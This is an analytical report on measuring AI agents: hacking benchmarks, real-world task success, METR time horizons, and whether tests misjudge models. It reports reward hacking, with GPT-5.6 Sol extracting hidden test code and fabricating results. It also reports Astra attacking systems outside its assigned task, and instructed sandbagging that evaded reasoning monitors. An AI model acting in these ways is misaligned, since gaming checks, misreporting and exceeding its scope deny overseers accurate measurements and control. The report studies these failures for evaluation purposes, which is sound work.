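Working in text also helped ARTEMIS. Both versions got into an old server that none of the professionals did. Modern browsers would not load the server's page, so the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

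Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each of them at least once. So its main difficulty was recognising which leads were worth pursuing, rather than doing the technical work. A year earlier, Claude had failed at the technical work when the British testers gave it hints.

The study is the best direct comparison so far, but its ten human participants are too few for a statistical test. It also favoured attackers, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. A normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks, which would have given people more time to pursue their leads. The winner had done a lot of scouting before receiving the computer for the job. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are now well behind the best.

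### Expert puzzles

No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's later figures for expert tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. These scores are too close to rank the two models.

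To calculate time horizons for hacking, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Under AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above that trend.

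It is impossible to tell how far above, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six every time. GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI has only a few human timings for these six tasks, so their estimated lengths could be quite wrong. Still, agents can be much faster than experts. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve one task that AISI thought might take an expert about 12 hours.

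### A 20-hour attack on a simulated company

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. With up to 100 million tokens per run, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten runs.

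The runs were more uneven than the average of 22 steps suggests. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. When Mythos Preview failed, it typically got only slightly further than Opus 4.6.

GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten runs in AISI's April results and in three of ten in the May update. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten. With so few runs, luck could explain the rise from three to six. The newer version's results on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, are better evidence of improvement. It was the first model to solve that range, succeeding in three of ten runs. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's office network, before it reached the industrial equipment.

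A 30% completion rate cannot be compared with an expert's, because the 20-hour estimate covers only how long the work would take, not how often an expert would succeed.

The range is also easier than a real company network in several ways:

- The attacker starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain.
- Nobody is defending the network, and it lacks defensive software that companies often have.
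- An agent loses nothing by setting off alarms, so it can try actions that might get a real intruder noticed and shut out.
- The network is small, whereas a complete operation against a real target can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, from a company that tests models' hacking ability.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access. It is an open question whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 could succeed against a well-defended network, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also notes.

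### The evidence that Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 partly answered the question about well-defended systems. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

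OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used many fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

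This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in software that its makers have worked hard to protect. There is less evidence for the rest of the definition. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI describes successes against only one browser and one operating system. It describes no complete attack on an organisation with people defending it. The results also come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get. That version is suitable for measuring Astra's ability, but not for judging what an ordinary customer can do with it.

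OpenAI's announcement includes no human baseline, and the Critical threshold doesn't require one. Both of its conditions concern what the model can do to a target, so Astra could meet them and still be slower or less reliable than the best human specialists. But finding new flaws in a hardened browser is specialist work, so it would be odd to describe a model that does it as "below human level".

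AISI's later findings are mostly about how agents behave. In September it reported that, in simulations, Astra attacked systems outside its assigned task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In July it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score, but it would not explain the working attacks that OpenAI describes.

### Below which humans?

By April 2026, "below human level" was no longer an accurate description of agents compared with novices. RAND, an American research institute, had earlier given a set of capture-the-flag puzzles to novices and to technical people, some with a background in security. Participants had eight hours and could use chatbots from August 2025, but almost nobody solved the harder puzzles. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet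 and Opus 4.6, solved every one of the same puzzles in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no useful knowledge of security, and a person stepped in only when a process froze.

The agents used newer models and could also act for themselves, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. At least one agent also benefited from another's earlier progress on the same target. Neither point matters much to someone defending a network, because a novice can now get both the newer model and the scaffold that lets it act.

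Novices may also soon be able to use such models without a developer's permission. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best models whose weights anyone can download were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, would have appeared between August and November. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a downloadable model, in July, it was still behind the leading American closed models.

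The claim that agents perform below the level of working security professionals became doubtful in December 2025, when an agent outscored nine out of ten professionals in ten hours on a real network. The agent still made more false reports and missed a serious weakness that most of the professionals found, so it is fairer to call it comparable to a good penetration tester on a short job than to call it better. Since spring 2026, "below human level" has no longer been a fair description of how agents perform on self-contained puzzles that take an expert up to a working day.

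The description could still hold when agents are compared with skilled teams that spend weeks breaking into a defended organisation unnoticed. AISI said in April 2026 that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but it had not announced a result from one on its blog by late October. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but warn that these will be much more complex and expensive. The results will depend on how good the defenders are, so evaluators will need human baselines for both attack and defence.

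## Why do agents that impress in demonstrations fail at realistic work?

Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company in only three of its ten runs, and nobody was defending the company. A recording of one of those three runs would show neither fact. Many people first see an agent in a recording like this, perhaps in a launch video, and then find that the same agent fails at their own work.

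### What a demonstration leaves out

A successful demonstration shows that an agent can do a task at least once. It usually leaves out the failed attempts, the cost, how the presenter chose the task, and how much people helped.

The choice of task matters because success varies widely between jobs that look similar to an outsider. At OpenAI, agents working alone complete 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Even an honest demonstration of a monitoring task doesn't show viewers how the agent would do on serving code.

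Human help is easy to miss because the finished product looks the same with or without it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. People also help before a run starts by writing a clear instruction, collecting the files and setting up the computer, all of which is part of the work in an ordinary job.

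A good result also says nothing about its price. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games cost about $19,000.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom from a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. The agent had to produce a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders, which are pictures that software computes from a 3D model. It delivered a good-looking render, but when evaluators opened its 3D model, they found a crude, malformed shape with no surface detail. The agent had made the picture with an image generator, so the picture did not show the room it had modelled.

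### How METR's tasks differ from a job

Tests with published success rates avoid some of these problems, because evaluators count the failures and fix the tasks in advance. The tasks themselves still differ from most paid work. METR lists several differences:

- A program can score the result.
- The agent doesn't have to deal with other people.
- The agent needs little prior context, such as earlier conversations or knowledge of an existing body of code.
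- There are few limits on resources.
- A single mistake usually costs little.

For the invoicing repair, for example, the instruction named the bug and a program checked twenty totals. In a real company, the same repair, swapping two steps in the code, might begin with a message from the accounts department that some invoices look wrong. Whoever takes it on has to find out which invoices, and ask whether the odd treatment of vouchers is a mistake or something a large customer once requested. They also have to know that the tax report uses the same figures, and avoid sending wrong invoices to customers while testing the repair.

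METR calls tasks with more of these complications "messier", and agents did worse on them in its original time-horizon study. On its page of current results, METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because the test tasks are much cleaner than real work.

An employee can ask what a request means, show a draft and correct it after criticism, but an agent in a test usually gets no reply from anyone. An agent that fails a realistic task in one attempt without feedback might therefore succeed with a colleague's help, although the colleague's time would then have to be counted as part of the work.

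### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Evaluators can measure one of these differences directly by scoring the same work twice. A program, such as a set of software tests, does the automatic scoring, and a person does the holistic scoring by judging whether the work could be used as it stands.

In 2025, METR staff reviewed code that one model had written for 18 software tasks and compared their judgement with the test results. The tasks were large, and the human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average. METR reports that the model performed substantially worse when its code was judged as a whole than when it was scored by tests alone. But the reviewers worked for METR rather than for the software projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

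METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison with a better design. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems reported in open-source projects. An agent has to fix each one, and automated tests check the fix. In the original projects, a developer would submit the fix as a pull request (PR), and a maintainer would decide whether to merge it into the main version.

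METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects and gave them 296 pull requests covering 95 problems. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the pull requests, and nearly all of the pull requests had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They judged each pull request as they would in their own project, except that they ignored any rule about including new tests.

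They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. This shows how much the decision varies between maintainers and occasions. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a score of 100% means the model's repairs would be merged as often as the human ones.

On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems. Going by METR's unadjusted figures, maintainers would have merged a solution to about 21%. Adjusting for inconsistent maintainers raises that to about 31%, leaving a gap that METR puts at 24 percentage points. So roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge.

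The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Sometimes the code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Sometimes it broke another part of the program or didn't solve the reported problem, and the tests missed these failures. Poor style also matters because maintainers have to read and change the code for years afterwards.

METR also checked whether the models scored poorly only because the maintainers were too strict. It counted a repair as good if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human repairs met this standard, but the models' scores were again roughly half of what the tests suggested.

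The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style, so it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The result mainly shows that an agent that scores 60% on SWE-bench can't necessarily resolve 60% of real problems unaided.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. The merge rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR includes only models that were the best of their time. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may write more acceptable code.

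The gap may help explain why METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, but a developer who has to repair half of an agent's apparently finished work can easily lose the time the agent saved.

### Projects for a paying client

Few freelance projects come with software tests, so the Remote Labor Index relies on human judgement throughout. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including 3D models, animations, audio editing, architectural drawings and web applications. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's.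 The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

When the index was new, the best agent scored 2.5%. The latest results came less than eight months later.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the launch of the index | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
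| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

A sixfold rise in under eight months is very fast, but better models don't account for all of it. The Center for AI Safety improved the set-up for the last three models. Each ran in its own company's coding product, with added mouse and keyboard control, more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the 15.8% figure may already be out of date.

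Even with that help, Fable 5 fell short of a professional on about five projects in six. Its redesign of an engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the evaluators still called it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded.

Failures also mean that an agent can cost less than a person per attempt but more per acceptable product. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, and the median project had cost the client $200. If the agent spent the full budget every time, each acceptable product would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), plus the cost of checking which products were acceptable. The true figure is lower because most projects finished within the budget.

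Human evaluation is slow, so the center tried to replace it with an AI judge that opens both products and compares them. The center tuned the judge to match people's verdicts on four older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To catch the fake bathroom render, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right application and look at it from several angles. Today's agents are bad at this, so an AI judge can miss the same faults that an AI worker makes.

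The results also show why time horizons can't simply be applied to other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, unlike in software, agents' success rate did not fall on projects that take people longer, and may even have risen slightly. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that took a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music by ear or trying out a fast-moving game.

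Scores are low partly because the tests require a finished product. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents that operate ordinary computer applications, the rate of full completion was 20.6%, far below the score with partial credit. An agent that meets nine of ten requirements on every task scores 90% with partial credit and zero for full completion. Which figure is more useful depends on how hard it is to find and fix the remaining error. A missing page number takes seconds to add, but a wrong measurement in a floor plan may mean redrawing the plan.

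The index still leaves out much of what freelancers do, because its designers excluded projects that required talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on tests like this to correlate with real usefulness. But they warn that because the tasks are so self-contained, even a high score would not mean agents could replace a whole profession.

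### Six days on an open research question

Unlike a freelancer, whose client knows what to ask for, a researcher has to work out what a good answer would look like as part of the job. Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research using "shadow evaluations", in which an agent tries to answer the question behind an unpublished paper. The agent can't have seen the answer in training or find it online, and the people who spent months on the question can judge the result.

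AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, describes the experiment. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers wrote down the papers' main research questions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of tokens and computing power to write a paper on each question. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers without hesitation.

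The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' records to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick checks on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Many of the faults that the human reviewers later found had already appeared in the agents' own AI reviews, but the agents added caveats to the text instead of trying something else. They also ignored explicit rules on the paper's length and how long to spend exploring.

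Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their token budget unused, although they could see how much remained and their instructions encouraged them to use it. A larger budget would probably not have helped in this case. GPT-4o gave up early on a much simpler puzzle in 2024, so agents still have this fault even though they have become much more capable.

The experiment is weak evidence about how far agents are below human researchers. It covered only two papers, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. There was also no human baseline. The original authors had months, and nobody knows whether another research team would have produced an acceptable paper in six days. The experiment is much better evidence about how agents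 fail, because the records show them abandoning good ideas for bad reasons. METR's November tests, in which agents were only borderline at designing evaluations, point to the same weakness in judgement.

### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence on realistic work might come from AI companies' own staff, who use agents in their jobs. OpenAI published such data in September 2026 and again in November. For the September data, it used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and sorted the rest by the estimated time a person would need. In the November update, the rate at which agents finished research tasks on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

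TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more of OpenAI's results by type of work.

| Type of task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

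In September OpenAI also said it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so a researcher can define the task and step in when the work goes wrong. Only that human help makes OpenAI's claim compatible with agents finishing about a third of half-day to full-day jobs when they work alone.

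Naam is much more sceptical in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. From OpenAI's data, he calculates that agents there have an 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, of only about 16 minutes. From a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, he gets about 9 minutes. Comparing these with the horizons implied by the models' benchmark scores, he finds that the benchmarks overstate real ability 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. He says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predict.

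OpenAI's published percentages support a figure close to his. The table below is based on METR's logistic curve, drawn through the success rates for the two groups of tasks. The calculation assumes task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each group's range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
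| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

This is only a rough check, because a curve through two points always fits perfectly and the 80% horizon lies far outside the range of the data. Naam had results for more task lengths, and he adjusted them before calculating his 16 minutes. But the table shows how much his argument depends on the choice of 80%. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, but much faster than the growth of the 80% horizon, which barely grew.

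#### Unclear requests

A likely reason the 80% horizon stays so short is that some real requests fail regardless of their length. The request may be ambiguous or impossible, or one of the agent's tools may be broken. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them.

Even a small share of these failures greatly shortens the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, as in the earlier example, and 15% of all requests are hopeless. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it now has to succeed at 94% of the others (0.80 ÷ 0.85). Although the agent is no less capable than before, its 80% horizon drops to about 10 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

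Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this problem, and he says the size of the adjustment hardly affects his overall conclusions. It does affect the 16-minute result, though, and nobody has published a good count of how many requests no competent person could have completed either.

Whether to make the adjustment depends on how the results will be used. Someone judging what the model can do should leave out impossible requests, but to decide how much work to hand over, they should keep the ambiguous ones, because a good employee would notice the ambiguity and ask for clarification.

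#### Familiarity with the code

METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers to a system take. When METR compared newcomers with maintainers, the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. OpenAI's researchers mostly work on systems they know, so if OpenAI's estimates refer to them, a task it estimates at 16 minutes might take one of METR's newcomers between 80 minutes and almost five hours.

Naam accepts that familiarity could account for a tenfold difference, but replies that his gaps are larger. Dividing his factor of 33 by 10 leaves only about 3. The factor of 33 also implies an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours, which METR didn't measure. Naam derived it from a general index of benchmark scores using a rule of thumb. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview. That makes the gap 15-fold, which is within the range that familiarity could explain. But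 Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using by October, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger.

OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, which weakens this defence of METR's chart. OpenAI describes them only as the time "a human would take", and nobody timed a person on these jobs. When METR had a model estimate the human effort behind the NanoGPT records, the model's guesses were too low wherever METR could check them. If OpenAI's estimates are also too low, agents are handling longer tasks than the figures show.

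#### Which tasks researchers hand over

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers decide each day what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement since March. At the success rates in the table of task types, agents would complete 52% of tasks if half were monitoring and half were serving code. If researchers learned to delegate three monitoring tasks for every serving code task, the rate would rise to about 66% with no change in the agents.

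Researchers' choice of tasks can also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers trust them with harder work, and OpenAI reported in September that they were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Tasks that would each take a person half an hour may differ greatly in difficulty, so if researchers now delegate the harder ones, the success rate on half-hour tasks can stay flat while the agents get better. Nobody can tell from the published rates which effect is larger. This uncertainty weakens Naam's claim about slow growth more than his claim about the current level.

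#### What counts as success

The November figures count only work that agents complete without help, but researchers normally watch, correct and redirect them. An agent that needs one sentence of advice during a six-hour job fails by this standard, though it may save the researcher most of a day. If half of all successes still involved such an intervention, as in the first half of the year, the total success rate would be near 70%, twice the 35% that agents achieve alone.

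The rates may also be too high. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers say that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier that accepts such work would count it as a success, just as the AI judge of freelance projects accepted two to three times as many projects as people did. OpenAI's classifier looks for evidence of the actual outcome, so it should be more reliable than a judge that only inspects the product, but its error rate matters a great deal at 80%.

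Naam is largely right about practical use. Someone who reads that an agent has a horizon of a working week and gives it a week of their own work will usually be disappointed, and it is not safe to leave even a half-hour job unchecked. But these data do not establish his stronger claim that METR's chart is badly wrong about how fast agents are improving. Most of the 33-fold gap could come from comparing the time insiders take with the time newcomers take, and growth looks slow mainly when measured at a success rate that a few hopeless requests can lower.

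OpenAI's researchers value their agents despite these success rates. Infobae reports that, in an internal poll, OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have its latest internal model or the help of a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. All but one chose the new model. They were choosing an assistant rather than a replacement for themselves. Some of their colleagues complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that someone has to review closely before using it in a larger experiment.

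## Can the tests misjudge an agent?

OpenAI's researchers find faults in their agents' work by reading it, but most test scores come from a program, and people read only some of the runs behind them. A score can be too high because the agent cheated or had already seen the answers, or too low because a task was broken or the agent held back. Scores that are too low are worse for release decisions, because a developer that underestimates a model may leave out necessary safeguards.

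### Scores that are too high

Suppose that in the invoicing repair, the agent can open a folder containing the twenty test orders and their correct totals. It could write a program that recognises those orders and prints the stored totals. The program would pass the test with the voucher bug still in place, which is an example of reward hacking. METR's automated and manual checks for reward hacking probably work best on tricks that someone has seen before or that the agent mentions in its reasoning, and nobody can count the runs they miss.

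Researchers can test a detector on runs where they already know whether the model misbehaved. METR's *Featured Research* lists MALT, a dataset of behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations, such as reward hacking and sandbagging. Some of the examples arose naturally, and others came from prompting a model to misbehave. A detector that catches 90% of these examples may still do worse on a newer model whose cheating is harder to spot.

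Leaked answers, or contamination, are harder to detect, because an agent that remembers a solution from its training data can produce a run that looks legitimate. Evaluators mostly check whether a model does better on public tasks than on private ones, or write tasks from material that appeared after its training. To prevent leaks, METR tests open models on its private tasks only through hosting companies that can run the model without retaining the data. These precautions work for a while, but new tasks can end up in training data once someone publishes them, and a model may do worse on private tasks just because they are harder.

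Incorrect work can also pass the scoring rules. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that had passed their tests. Human reviewers catch such errors well, but having them check every run costs too much.

Companies can inflate a model's score even when the model doesn't cheat. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had quietly raised some of its published scores, and that some experts suspected "benchmaxxing", which means re-running evaluations under different conditions to get the highest result. Suppose a model's true success rate on a 100-task test is 70%. If a company tries five set-ups that make no real difference and reports the best result, it will report about 75% on average, because scores vary by chance and it picks the highest. Trying several set-ups is good practice in a safety evaluation, which aims to measure the model's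 best performance, but the best set-up must then be run again to get a score that isn't inflated by chance.

Readers can correct for this only if the company says what it did. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that Astra's system card doesn't always explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The card doesn't give the number of questions in one internal hallucination test.

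### The three horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not get a usable result for a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because of reward hacking. METR (2026) ran Sol on its time-horizon suite and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

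METR then calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count an attempt as a failure if the agent cheats. A time horizon is supposed to measure whether an agent can do the work, and an agent that copies the answer hasn't done it. But the agent might have been able to do the work honestly, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low.

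The argument for counting them as successes is that the agent got the result the scoring program checks for, and that finding a hole in a test takes skill. But skill at hacking is weak evidence that the agent could have written the software. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* by Transformer puts the figure with them counted as successes at nearly seven working weeks, which is almost certainly too high as a measure of software engineering.

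Discarding attempts in which the agent cheated is a compromise, but it assumes that the agent cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining attempts make it look better than it is.

The methods can give very different results on a single task. For example, an agent might make ten attempts, of which two are honest successes, three are honest failures and five are cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two out of five) if the cheating attempts are discarded. The true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the five the agent could have solved honestly. If all ten attempts were cheating, discarding them would leave none from which to calculate a rate. This happened to METR on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong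 model, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the choice between them depends on a judgement about cheating rather than on anything Sol did. All three also depend on METR having found the cheating. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can change how often a model cheats, so another evaluator with the same tasks might have got different figures. Two of the three are also far above 16 hours, and METR doesn't trust its suite in that range.

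METR still had to assess the risk, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. This is a reasonable guess, but much weaker than a measurement, because the scores came from the developer and a trend can't reveal a model that departs from it.

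Sol also cheated outside METR's suite. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, quotes the system card, where OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

### Scores that are too low

A weak scaffold, a small token budget or a broken task can hide what a model is able to do. The task in the invoicing example would be broken if the scoring program accepted a total written as "12.50" but rejected "12.5", or if it called a function by a name that wasn't in the instruction. An agent could then repair the bug correctly and still fail every time.

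OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro found tasks that reject correct solutions in this way. Such tasks limit the score an agent can earn honestly. If 10 tasks out of 100 reject every correct solution that doesn't match some unstated detail, a perfect agent should score 90%, and an agent that scores 85% has solved 94% of the sound tasks. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the agent is very unlikely to have guessed the unstated details and may have seen them in training.

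Broken tasks are among the easier errors to find. If every strong model fails the same task, a person can read the failed solutions and check whether they were right. But checking failures will not reveal tests that accept wrong work, so fixing only the tasks found this way will raise scores while wrong solutions continue to pass.

A test that works properly can also become too easy for newer agents. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours and $168 in tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted attack path, so there was no intended solution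 that a model could have seen before. AISI says the results show only the minimum these models can do, and that new kinds of behaviour in the runs suggest they can do more than it has described.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is much harder to detect than a broken task. An agent that holds back produces the same failed run as an agent that can't do the job. Evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging in an agent's reasoning, or for scores that don't fit with its results on other tests.

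OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the first method. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform strategically in evaluations and evade the programs that monitor its reasoning, Astra was able to do so undetected. Because Astra was following instructions, this is evidence that it can underperform undetected, not that it tends to. But it means that finding no trace of sandbagging in Astra's reasoning is weak evidence that there was none.

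GPT-6.2 Astra may be a case of the second kind. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's general biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi says the best explanation is that the model sensed it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well, whether deliberately or not. That is possible, but the results don't establish it. The outside tests were different from OpenAI's, and another evaluator, SecureBio, found some improvements and some declines. OpenAI had also changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, which could have lowered its biology score if the change was active during the tests.

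### Noticing a test and acting on it

To sandbag on its own initiative, a model would normally have to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it has become more common. In an experimental training run at OpenAI, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, and METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A rise during training isn't surprising, since this kind of training consists largely of graded tasks, and thinking about the grader can help a model score well.

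A model's score isn't necessarily wrong just because the model knows it is being tested. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, as well as about the task. This becomes "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result was meant to show.

In the invoicing repair, an agent might write that the hidden tests will probably include orders with vouchers, and then fix the calculation properly. That would be metagaming, but the pass would still be genuine. If it instead wrote special code for the orders it expected in the tests and left the bug unfixed, that would be oversight gaming.

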